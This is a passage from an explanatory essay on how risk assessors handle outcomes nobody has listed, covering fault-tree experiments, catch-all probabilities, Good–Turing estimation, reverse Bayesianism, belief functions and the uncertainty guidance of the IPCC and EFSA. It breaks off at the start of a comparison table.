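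An assessor could therefore change what readers worry about without changing any facts. If she lists "drift onto neighbouring gardens" and "drift into streams" on separate lines, readers will probably take drift more seriously than if she lists drift once. If she omits torn gloves, they may hardly notice the omission, even if they have worn torn gloves themselves.

Later psychologists disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

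- Availability: people don't think of the missing causes because nothing on the page reminds them.
- Ambiguity: people do think of a missing cause, but put it under one of the remaining branches. They might count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, for example.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow told participants stories of varying credibility about where the fault tree came from. In separate tasks, they asked people to think of causes and to sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity could make the problem worse.

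Of the three explanations, only forgetting the battery is necessarily a mistake. Someone who puts it under another branch has still counted it, so her total may be sensible. Someone who trusts the tree is also reasoning sensibly if competent people usually draw such trees, because a competent mechanic is unlikely to leave out the battery. Readers of official assessments have similar grounds for trust, but that trust misleads them when the assessors have left out something important.

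The experiments differ from real assessments in two other ways. First, Fischhoff and colleagues removed familiar causes of failure, whereas a professional assessor is more likely to omit something rare, so the experiments could exaggerate the size of the error. Second, drivers can remember a flat battery if prompted, but no prompt would have helped an assessor in 1960 to remember that CFCs destroy ozone, because nobody knew it yet. Deciding how much probability the catch-all should get is harder in such a case, because there is no full tree for comparison.

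### Was it obvious all along?

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how easily anybody could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It makes a hazard that nobody had thought of look like one that somebody ignored. Farman said of the Antarctic that with hindsight it was "perfectly obvious" where scientists should have looked, and that he was as guilty as anyone.

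The European Environment Agency's suggestion that CFCs showed warning signs from the start has the same problem. Besides their novelty, the agency cites how long they lasted and how far they spread. These are also among the Augsburg group's indicators, and regulators could not have used them to work out what the harm would be. Lovelock knew in 1973 that the gases lasted and spread, because he had been measuring them far from any factory, but he still could not think of a hazard.

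Warnings are also easy to find after a disaster. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 chemicals, each prompts a worried letter, and 5 turn out to be harmful. An inquiry into each of those 5 will find a letter on file and may conclude that the regulators ignored a clear warning. But the other 995 chemicals prompted letters too, so at the time a chemical with a letter had only a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful. To judge the regulators fairly, the inquiry would also have to look at the letters about harmless chemicals.

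The Agency's claim that most of its case studies involved institutional ignorance calls for caution, because its editors were looking for lessons from early warnings and so had good reason to choose hazards that somebody had warned about. We cannot infer from these cases how often information about a hazard exists before a disaster. Some of the cases are still damning. For example, a British committee warned in the 1960s that giving antibiotics to farm animals could breed resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

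Dates help to separate the cases. BSE was a surprise when vets identified it as a new disease of cattle in 1986, and the Agency counts this as societal ignorance. But officials soon had specific questions. The Ministry of Agriculture's early position depended on cows not passing the disease to their calves, yet research to check this did not begin until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. A favoured explanation of BSE's origin was scrapie, a related disease of sheep, but experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie did not begin until 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain.

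Throughout this time, the government reassured the public that there was no evidence of harm. If officials count only the results of finished studies, they leave out every hazard that nobody has studied, including those they have already named. Somebody could have made this criticism in 1988, without knowing how the research would turn out.

However, written records can also leave out what people knew. Shanklin's letter survives because he wrote to an institution that kept its correspondence. Farman complained of a "huge gulf" between the people who wrote papers and those who made the observations. Many of those observers never wrote to anybody, and neither did most of the farm workers who knew about defaced labels and broken equipment. An inquiry that finds nothing on file may conclude that nobody had thought of a hazard, even though some people knew about it and were never asked.

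## Can a probability be given to outcomes nobody has listed?

An assessor who suspects that her list of outcomes is incomplete could add an entry for whatever is missing and give it a probability. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked out several ways to do this.

She can't rely on arithmetic to warn her that something is missing. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but she can achieve this with any list at all, by giving each item a positive weight w and dividing by the total:

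pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The roulette player's probability of 1/37 for each number is correct on the condition that the ball does not land in the 00 pocket. The ball has a 37/38 probability of missing that pocket, and multiplying the two gives the true probability of 1/38. She leaves out this multiplication because she takes the condition to be certain.

### Adding "something else"

Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces a discussion among statisticians, published in 1962, about whether a catch-all hypothesis can cover the possibilities nobody has listed. George Barnard argued that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, answered that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else".

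Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with Bayes's theorem. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. When evidence arrives, the statistician multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the posterior probabilities.

Suppose fish are dying in a stream below wheat fields. An assessor gives weedkiller run-off a prior of 0.6, low oxygen 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. She then learns that all the dead fish are eels, although the stream has plenty of other fish. She puts the likelihood of this at 0.02 if run-off is the cause and 0.01 if low oxygen is.

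She also needs a likelihood for "something else". If the real cause is a disease that attacks only eels, the likelihood is close to 1. If it is a spill of some other poison, the likelihood may be close to 0. She doesn't know what the something else is, so she can't choose between these figures. Call the unknown likelihood L. The posterior probability of the catch-all is:

0.1L / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1L) = 0.1L / (0.015 + 0.1L)

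| L | Run-off | Low oxygen | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

Depending on L, she should be either certain that the cause is on her list or fairly confident that it isn't. Barnard made the same objection by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

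Savage conceded that this likelihood would be vague, but thought the catch-all was workable as long as its own probability was "definitely very small". A very small probability is not always enough, because if the assessor had started with 0.66, 0.33 and only 0.01 for the catch-all, the catch-all could still have reached 0.38. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine the temptation to leave implausible alternatives out of the calculation. Leaving them out is safest when a listed hypothesis made the evidence likely. If run-off had made the dead eels 50 per cent likely instead of 2 per cent, the catch-all could not have risen above 0.25, even from a prior of 0.1. An assessor should therefore worry most that her list is incomplete when nothing on it made the evidence likely.

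The assessor should also worry when she reasons by elimination. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes how investigators reject the available theories until one is left and then infer that it is true. Suppose water samples rule out run-off but give no evidence about the other causes. Dividing the remaining priors, 0.3 and 0.1, by their sum gives low oxygen a probability of 0.75 and "something else" 0.25. Investigators who had forgotten to include "something else" would now be certain that the cause was low oxygen.

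Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought Barnard was exaggerating the problem. In his view, a posterior probability describes only the hypotheses people have suggested, on the condition that there are no others. The table supports him up to a point, because run-off stays four times as probable as low oxygen whatever L is. When Barnard objected that nobody knows whether the condition is true, I. J. Good told him to make a conditional bet, which the parties call off if the condition fails.

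This works for bets but not for most decisions about risk. If a minister approves a weedkiller because the listed hazards are improbable, and an unlisted one then poisons people, nobody can undo her decision as they could call off a bet and return the stake. She needs to know the probability of harm from any cause, listed or not. People who read risk assessments know at the start that the figures are conditional, but Egon Pearson's remark about conditional probabilities applies to them too: "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

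### Counting the kinds seen once

Good had already published a method, in 1953, for estimating the probability of unlisted outcomes from data rather than opinion. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codes. Statisticians now call it Good–Turing estimation.

Suppose that the weedkiller's manufacturer has received 400 accident reports and sorted them into kinds, such as splashed eyes, rashes and dead bees. Twenty of these kinds have come up only once. If n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of reports, the method gives:

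P(the next report is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N = 20/400 = 0.05

To see why, we can pick one of the 400 reports at random and treat it as the latest to arrive. It would be of a new kind only if none of the other 399 reports was of the same kind, which is true of 20 of the 400.

The algebra confirms this. Let pⱼ be the probability that any given report is of kind j. The expected value of n₁/N is then:

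Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(N−1), summed over every kind j

The factor (1 − pⱼ)^(N−1) is the chance that kind j has not come up in N − 1 reports, so the sum is also the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after N − 1 reports. The manufacturer doesn't need to know what those kinds are or how many exist.

If the kinds of outcome missing from 400 reports have a total probability of 0.05, that probability is probably spread over many rare kinds, such as fifty with a probability of 0.001 each. A single kind with a probability of 0.05 would almost never be missing from 400 reports (0.95⁴⁰⁰ is about one in 800 million), but a kind with a probability of 0.001 would be missing about 67 per cent of the time.

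The estimate depends on how the manufacturer sorts the reports. A clerk who separates rashes on the hand from rashes on the neck will find more kinds that have come up only once. If 60 kinds have come up only once, the estimate rises to 0.15, although the accidents are the same. The method also assumes that the reports are independent and that the probabilities stay the same.

This last assumption fails when the technology changes. Suppose all 400 reports came from farmers who spray from tractors, and the manufacturer starts selling a version for drones. If half of next year's reports come from drone users, and 40 per cent of those are of new kinds, the chance that a report is new becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.225. The manufacturer couldn't have estimated the 40 per cent from its tractor reports. Slow harms cause a similar problem. The first reports on DES, for example, could not have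 included cancers that appeared many years later.

An agency could instead count its own past surprises. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* mentions a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin in which a person bases the probability of the catch-all on how often she has been unaware of something before. If 6 of 60 earlier weedkillers turned out to have a serious hazard missing from their assessments, the agency could start with a probability of 0.1 for the next one. This is reasonable if the next weedkiller resembles the others. Steele and Stefánsson's later book, *Beyond Uncertainty*, argues that people should be especially open to surprises when a technology is radically new. The agency would then have a reason to choose a figure above 0.1, but no data for deciding how far above.

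### What happens when somebody finds the missing outcome

Economists usually model an uncertain person by listing the possible states of the world. She knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that such models cannot represent someone who has never thought of a possibility. As Rathke (2024) summarises their result, an unaware person who meets some well-established conditions on knowledge must in fact be aware of everything.

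A version of the argument uses four assumptions:

- If a person is unaware of something, she does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- She can never know that she is unaware of a particular thing.
- She knows anything that is true in every state.

Suppose the roulette player is unaware of the 00 pocket, and call this fact U. By the second assumption she is unaware of U, so by the first she does not know that she does not know U. By the third assumption she never knows U, so "she does not know U" is true in every state. The fourth assumption then implies that she knows that she does not know U, which is a contradiction. Under these four assumptions, she therefore cannot be unaware of 00.

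The fourth assumption is the easiest to doubt. A person who has never heard of a 00 pocket knows nothing about statements that mention it, even those that are true in every state. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) reply that the 1998 theorem does not show what people have taken it to show. They distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why the standard models should fail for two of them.

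An assessor also needs to know what to do when her list of possible outcomes grows. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build states from the acts a person can choose and the consequences she can think of. Each state assigns one consequence to every act. A farmer who can spray or hoe, and who thinks only of a good or a poor harvest, has 2² = 4 states. If she discovers that either method could also make her ill, she has 3² = 9. If she instead discovers a third way of weeding, she has 2³ = 8.

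Karni and Vierø prove that, if her preferences meet certain conditions, the farmer will keep the ratios between her old probabilities when she discovers a new consequence. Suppose she gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then discovers a third and gives it 0.1. She splits the remaining 0.9 in the old proportions, so the first two become 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism". If she later learned that the third outcome was impossible, she would use ordinary Bayesian updating to divide the other two by 0.9, which returns them to 0.7 and 0.3.

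Their rule does not require her to choose 0.1. Karni and Vierø admit that their model does not determine the new outcome's probability, and point out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where a prior comes from either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the new outcome's probability is usually what an assessor most wants to know. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that restricts the possible answers further. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model to discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

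### Another tenant and another coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no rule of this sort can be right in general. In her first example, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear somebody singing in the shower, and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant.

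You have no reason to favour Bob over the landlord now, so you might give them 0.4 each and the other tenant 0.2. This raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6. But "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" used to have the same probability, and keeping that ratio would mean giving the other tenant a probability of zero.

In her other example, somebody is about to toss a fair British ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability you give Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion's, which perhaps falls to 0.4.

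In both cases, two outcomes start out equally probable, and you then discover a second way for one of them to happen. Yet you should keep the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob in the flat case, and change the ratio between those of heads and the lion in the coin case. A rule that uses only your old probabilities can't give the right answer in both cases.

Risk assessors meet both cases, and which one applies depends on how they estimated the total risk. If an assessor added up the known ways the weedkiller could poison sprayers, discovering another should raise her total, just as the probability of a tenant rose. But she may have taken the total from hospital records, which show that 2 per cent of sprayers fall ill each year, and assumed that all of them absorbed the product through the skin. If she then learns that they can also inhale it, the total should stay at 2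 per cent, and she should attribute less of it to the skin.

Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples of another kind. In one, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her go into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less probable relative to their simply being warm friends. In another example, you wonder whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. It then occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

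Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratios should stay the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani replies that her coin example is also a counterexample to a formal version of this restriction. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps the probabilities of heads and the lion equal. You could then give them 0.45 each and Stonehenge 0.1, which would make a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads.

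Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by splitting the process into two steps. A person first works out how the discovery changes her set of possibilities, then extends her beliefs to the new set. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, re-examines the standard arguments for Bayesian updating. He finds that arguments that support the same response to new evidence lead to different rules for new possibilities.

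Mahtani thinks that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you were visiting Bob for the first time, in what looked like shared accommodation, you would hardly be surprised to meet a second tenant. If you had already stayed many times in a small flat with Bob and the landlord, you would be astonished. She argues that something already in your mind must explain this difference. Her argument is persuasive for tenants, since everyone knows that flats can have several, but less so for a hazard like ozone loss before 1974. Mahtani does not try to apply her account to radically new concepts.

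### Leaving some belief unassigned

An assessor who can't defend a single probability for the catch-all could give a range. Karni and Vierø describe a model by Asen Kochov in which a person knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete. Her beliefs are a set of probability distributions, which she revises as the picture becomes more precise.

Giving the prior as a range does not solve the problem of the dead eels. Suppose the assessor puts "something else" between 0.01 and 0.2, keeps run-off twice as probable as low oxygen, and allows L to be anything from 0 to 1. The posterior for "something else" can then lie anywhere between 0 and 0.94. More evidence may widen the range. With the original prior of 0.1, the upper limit was 0.87, but it rises to 0.997 if only eels die in a second stream as well and the likelihoods are again 0.02, 0.01 and L. The lower limit stays at 0. She can narrow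 the range only by ruling out some values of L, and to do that she needs some idea of what the "something else" might be.

Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, let her leave part of her belief uncommitted. She starts with one unit of belief, called mass, and can assign some of it to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For the eels, she might assign:

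- 0.5 to run-off
- 0.2 to "run-off or low oxygen"
- 0.3 to "run-off, low oxygen or none of these"

Her belief in a possibility is the mass that specifically supports it, and its plausibility is all the mass compatible with it. Run-off has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, while "none of these" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. An ordinary probability of 0.3 for "none of these" would look the same whether she had evidence against her list or merely no evidence that it was complete. She can distinguish these cases with belief functions. If water samples suggested that neither listed cause was at work, she could move 0.2 of the mass from the last line to "none of these" alone, which would raise its belief to 0.2 and leave its plausibility at 0.3.

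Dempster's rule for combining evidence has a well-known difficulty when two sources disagree. The rule multiplies the sources' masses, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales what is left to sum to 1. Suppose that one laboratory assigns a mass of 0.99 to run-off and 0.01 to toxic algae, while another assigns 0.99 to low oxygen and 0.01 to toxic algae. They agree only on algae, which has a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling turns this into 1, so the assessor would be certain of a cause that both laboratories considered very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule with an example of this form.

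Philippe Smets proposed keeping the contradictory mass of 0.9999 instead of discarding it, and treating it as a possible sign that the truth is not on the list. This is more sensible, but a large contradiction could also mean that one laboratory mixed up its samples. Somebody would have to check, as with the conflicting rat studies.

### Does the number of lines matter?

All of these methods except Good–Turing rely on people's estimates, which depend on how the list is divided. In the fault-tree experiments, for example, people judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches.

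Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that the wording of a question can also have this effect. They asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. Those whose version contrasted Sunday with the rest of the week gave higher answers than those whose version brought all seven days to mind. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies of what they called partition dependence. They proposed that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

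If Fox and Clemen are right, an agency can accidentally lower the probability people give to unlisted hazards by splitting the listed ones into more categories. With three named hazards and a "something else" category, people would start from a probability of 1/4 for each. If the agency split the three hazards into nine, they would start from 1/10, although nobody had learned anything about what was missing.

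The economists Ahn and Ergin turned this behaviour into a formal theory, which Karni and Vierø summarise. Each event E has a degree of support v(E), and a person's probability for it is that support divided by the total for all the events on her list:

P(E) = v(E) / Σ v(F), summed over every event F on the list

The support for two halves of an event need not add up to the support for the whole. Suppose that "drift" has a support of 4 and the catch-all, "something else", has a support of 2. The catch-all then has a probability of 2/6, or 0.33. If the agency splits "drift" into "drift into gardens" and "drift into streams", each with a support of 3, the catch-all's probability falls to 2/8, or 0.25.

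An agency could test for this by giving the same experts two versions of the list, one short and one long. If the probability they give the catch-all changes a lot, that probability reflects the list's layout more than the experts' knowledge.

### Would you bet on it?

A committed Bayesian could say that the assessor has a probability for the catch-all whether or not she writes one down. She could be offered a ticket that pays £100 if, within ten years, somebody finds a serious hazard that is not in her assessment. If she would pay at most £5 for the ticket, and would sell it for anything more, she is treating the probability as 0.05.

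An official's decisions are bets. Suppose that a weedkiller is worth 10 units to the country if it has no hidden hazard and −100 if it does. If p is the probability of a hidden hazard, approval is worthwhile when 10(1 − p) − 100p > 0, which means p is below 1/11, or about 0.09. An official who approves the weedkiller but says that no probability can be given to a hidden hazard is still acting as if p were below 1/11. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a formal theory along these lines, in which a person's choices reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence.

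The argument shows that refusing to give a number does not make a decision neutral, but it reveals less about the assessor's beliefs than it seems to. If a hidden hazard would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, approval makes sense only when p is below 0.01, and nobody knows how large a loss an unidentified hazard would cause. The ticket also pays only if somebody finds the hazard, so she might price it low because she expects nobody to look. And she might pay no more than £2 for the ticket but refuse to sell it for less than £20, which would suggest a probability range of 0.02 to 0.20.

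The more practical reply is that the number doesn't show what to prepare for. Suppose the probability of a hidden hazard is 0.05. If the hazard is liver damage, the agency should arrange blood tests for sprayers. If it is harm to bees, the agency should have hives counted. The 0.05 doesn't help it choose between them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on the risks of advanced AI, go further and argue that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can describe the possible outcomes. That is too strong for a single catch-all, since "something not on this list" is one event and can have a probability like any other. Their argument is stronger for damages, because estimating the damage from an event requires some idea of what the event is.

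Even so, the catch-all can affect a choice between broad options. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this at anywhere near the necessary scale, and its side effects are mostly unknown. They recommend a "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of outcomes that a person thinks she may later be able to describe, rather than everything she is unaware of. With it, she can reject a plan that looks good on the listed outcomes alone.

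Suppose the listed outcomes of full deployment are worth 20 units on average, and the decision-maker gives the catch-all for unlisted outcomes a probability of 0.1 and an average value of −300. Full deployment is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12 units, so she should turn it down. A small trial might be worth only 3 units on the listed outcomes, but if it limited the average loss from a surprise to 20, it would be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 units. She would then have a reason to prefer the trial even though she couldn't say what the surprise might be.

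Nobody could defend the figure of −300, and with −150 full deployment would come out ahead, at +3. The minister can avoid choosing between them by working out where the answer changes. At a probability of 0.1, full deployment is worthwhile only if the average loss from unlisted outcomes is less than 180 units, nine times the average benefit from the listed ones. She may not know whether the loss would be below that threshold, but she would have to believe so to approve the plan.

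## How can a written assessment state what it does not know?

A minister who must judge whether unlisted losses would stay below some threshold usually has only a written report to rely on. Several organisations have rules for what authors should write when they can't defend a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first gave all its authors such rules for its 2001 report and has revised them twice since.

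### Confidence and likelihood

In the current version, the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Where these ratings allow, authors combine them into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also defend a probability, they describe it with fixed terms. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" 1 per cent or less.

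Confidence is different from probability. A statistician can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while a man at the races who gives an unfamiliar horse the same chance may only mean that he has no idea. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the rules for the 2001 report tied each level of confidence to a range of probabilities, with medium confidence at 33 to 67 per cent, so readers could easily have confused these two cases. Mastrandrea and colleagues put confidence and probability on separate scales and told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

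The note warns that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system, and that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It therefore suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This can bring out something that only one author knows, but it can't help with something that none of them knows.

Another IPCC rule could have left serious hazards out of the reports. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in "areas of major concern". Findings about a hazard that few people have studied will usually have low confidence, so they are included only if somebody already considers the hazard important. IPCC authors have used this exception more freely since a 2012 special report on extreme events, which stressed that information about disasters can be useful even when nobody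 is very sure of it.

### Outcomes that nobody can rule out

The IPCC's sixth assessment, its most recent full one, gave more space to what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. One example concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which the IPCC judged very likely to be between 2 and 5°C. Its definition of "very likely" leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that the true value lies outside this range, and the report still considers values above 5°C.

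Under very high emissions, the assessment's likely range for sea level rise by 2100 was about 0.6 to 1 metre. This range includes only processes in which the authors had at least medium confidence. Some glaciologists think that floating ice shelves in Antarctica could break up and expose ice cliffs so tall that they would collapse under their own weight. The authors had low confidence in this process, but said that because of it and others like it they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. They could not give a probability for such a rise.

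The assessment presented the higher figure with a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. A planner can use this without knowing how likely it is. She could build a sea wall for a 1-metre rise on foundations that would support a taller one, and follow reports on the ice shelves to find out whether she needs the taller wall. The assessment also gave the range of dates by which the sea might reach a given height, so she can estimate how long she might have to decide.

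The IPCC's authors have found unknown unknowns harder to write about than known unknowns such as a collapsing ice cliff. Ha-Duong recounts that the panel's second assessment, in 1995, defined a surprise as a rapid, non-linear response of the climate. He objects that 50 years without any climate change would be neither rapid nor non-linear but would certainly surprise climate scientists. The rules for the third assessment acknowledged that, strictly speaking, a surprise is an outcome nobody anticipated, and the rules for the fourth and fifth did not discuss surprise. The word returned in the sixth assessment, in the title of a section on IPCC authors' treatment of abrupt change and tipping points.

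The IPCC's seventh assessment is under way, and experts could comment on the first draft of its physical science volume until 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The 2010 rules are probably still in force, because the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in February 2026, cites them when it explains how authors state their confidence. The panel has not formally approved the briefing. One of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. *Confident, likely, or both* reports complaints that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

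The IPCC's *AR7 WGI Chapter outlines* (2026) now give abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points their own chapter, which must also cover the limitations of observations and models.

### A conclusion with its conditions attached

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on matters such as pesticides and food additives. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) tells assessors to list every source of uncertainty they can identify and to use a probability, or a range of probabilities, to express the combined effect of as many of them as possible. They may use expert judgement where they lack data. They describe the remaining sources in words and state their assumptions about them, and the numerical conclusion holds only if those assumptions do.

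EFSA does not allow assessors to call any of these remaining uncertainties "negligible" or "unlikely to matter". Such descriptions express a judgement about size, which EFSA wants included in the probability, where others can check it. If the remaining uncertainties are so serious that the probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the assessors have to report that they can't reach a conclusion.

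In the invented weedkiller assessment, they might write: "If sprayers' gloves are intact, we are 95 per cent certain that the average dose is below the safe limit." Let A be the condition that the gloves are intact. The probability that the dose is below the limit is then:

P(below) = 0.95 × P(A) + P(below | not A) × (1 − P(A))

The assessors have not estimated P(A) or the chance of a safe dose with torn gloves. If a labour inspector gives A a probability of 0.6, the first term is 0.57 and the second can be anything from 0 to 0.40, so the overall probability lies between 0.57 and 0.97. The minister now knows to ask about gloves, which she would have had no reason to do if the report had said only "95 per cent certain".

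The method depends on keeping the condition next to the figure. A newspaper or a licensing official could easily copy "95 per cent" and leave out the condition about gloves, just as the condition about monthly inspections was left out in the story of the hydrogen valves. The method also covers only the sources of uncertainty that assessors managed to list.

David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, include a place for the ones they did not. They distinguish five levels of uncertainty, which apply to the weedkiller as follows:

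1. Events: nobody knows whether a storm will wash the product into the stream next year.
2. Parameters: the assessors are unsure how often such storms come.
3. Models: they are unsure which equations best describe how the product moves through soil.
4. Known inadequacies: they know that none of their models includes torn gloves.
5. Unknown inadequacies: the models leave out something that nobody has noticed.

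The first three levels arise within the models, and assessors can usually put numbers on them. The fourth corresponds roughly to what Wynne calls indeterminacy, and the fifth to what he calls ignorance. The match is imperfect because a condition everyone has forgotten belongs on the fifth level until someone remembers it. For example, the scientists who forecast three weeks of restrictions on Cumbrian sheep could not have listed acid soil as a known inadequacy.

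Spiegelhalter and Riesch suggest describing the last two levels by grading the quality of the evidence, using a scale from medicine whose top grade means that further research is very unlikely to change the estimate. But an assessor can judge this only for research she can imagine. In 1960 she could correctly have given the top grade to the evidence that CFCs were not poisonous to breathe, but no study of breathing would have shown that the gases deplete ozone.

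### Sixty-three studies of the same technologies

Even with grades and conditions, an assessment gives readers a single answer from one team. Stirling argues that experts should instead give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence and the assumptions behind each.

His main evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of energy technologies, such as coal and nuclear power. Each estimated the economic cost of the technologies' effects on health and the environment. Many gave a tiny margin of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges overlapped so much that a government could have cited peer-reviewed work for almost any ranking of the technologies.

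This shows that readers of a single study would have been badly misled about how much its authors knew. But the rankings may not all have been equally reasonable, since some of the studies may have been out of date or careless. A plural report therefore needs to explain why its interpretations differ and how strong each one is, or it could make a weak minority view look as good as a well-supported one.

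With several interpretations in front of her, a minister still has to choose. Stirling mentions rules for this, and invented figures show how they work. Suppose that the benefits of three policies depend on whether an optimistic or a pessimistic view of a weedkiller is correct:

| Policy | Optimistic view correct | Pessimistic view correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spray every field | 10 | −20 |
| Spray half the fields | 6 | −5 |
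| Hoe by hand | 2 | 2 |

She should spray every field if she wants the best possible outcome, or hoe if she wants to avoid the worst. She could also minimise her greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what she gets and the best she could have got. That figure is 22 if she sprays everything, 8 if she hoes and 7 if she sprays half, so under this rule she should spray half. The three rules lead to different policies from the same science, and she must defend her choice of rule.

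Stirling says the Bank of England's interest-rate committee already works in something like this way, with reports that explain why individual members recommended different things. The comparison is useful, but it makes plural advice look better than it should, because nobody can recall a persistent chemical the way the committee can correct a mistake at a later meeting.

He also took part in a 2003 British scientific review of genetically modified crops, which reported gaps in knowledge and differing views and gave "neither a red nor a green light". He found that supporters and critics worked together better when neither side had to win. But the committee's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 nobody had repeated the experiment.

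Civil servants told Stirling that plural results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but when he presented some to the minister Mo Mowlam, she welcomed them. This is only one minister's reaction, but it suggests that officials can be wrong about what their superiors can use. A minister might like plural advice for a bad reason, because it lets her pick the interpretation that suits her. Stirling replies that a single definitive answer is even easier to manipulate, because the pressure that produced it is invisible.

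Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives an example of what a single number can leave out. Nuclear regulators long used models suggesting that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. Stirling counts four meltdowns with such releases, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and calculates an actual rate of more than one per 4,000 reactor-years.

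Four meltdowns at that rate imply about 16,000 reactor-years of experience. The same earthquake and tsunami caused the three at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count two accidents, or one per 8,000 reactor-years. If the models had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.016, and the chance of two or more would have been about one in 8,000. Western models did not cover Chernobyl's reactor, a Soviet design without a full containment building. If Chernobyl is left out, one accident remains, and the chance of at least one would have been about 1.6 per cent, which is much weaker evidence against the models. A report could still print the modelled figure beside the historical record, so that readers can see the gap and ask what explains it.

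### Which kinds of unknown fit on the page?

These practices differ in how much of Wynne's classification they can hold:

| Practice | Risk | Uncertainty | Indeterminacy | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
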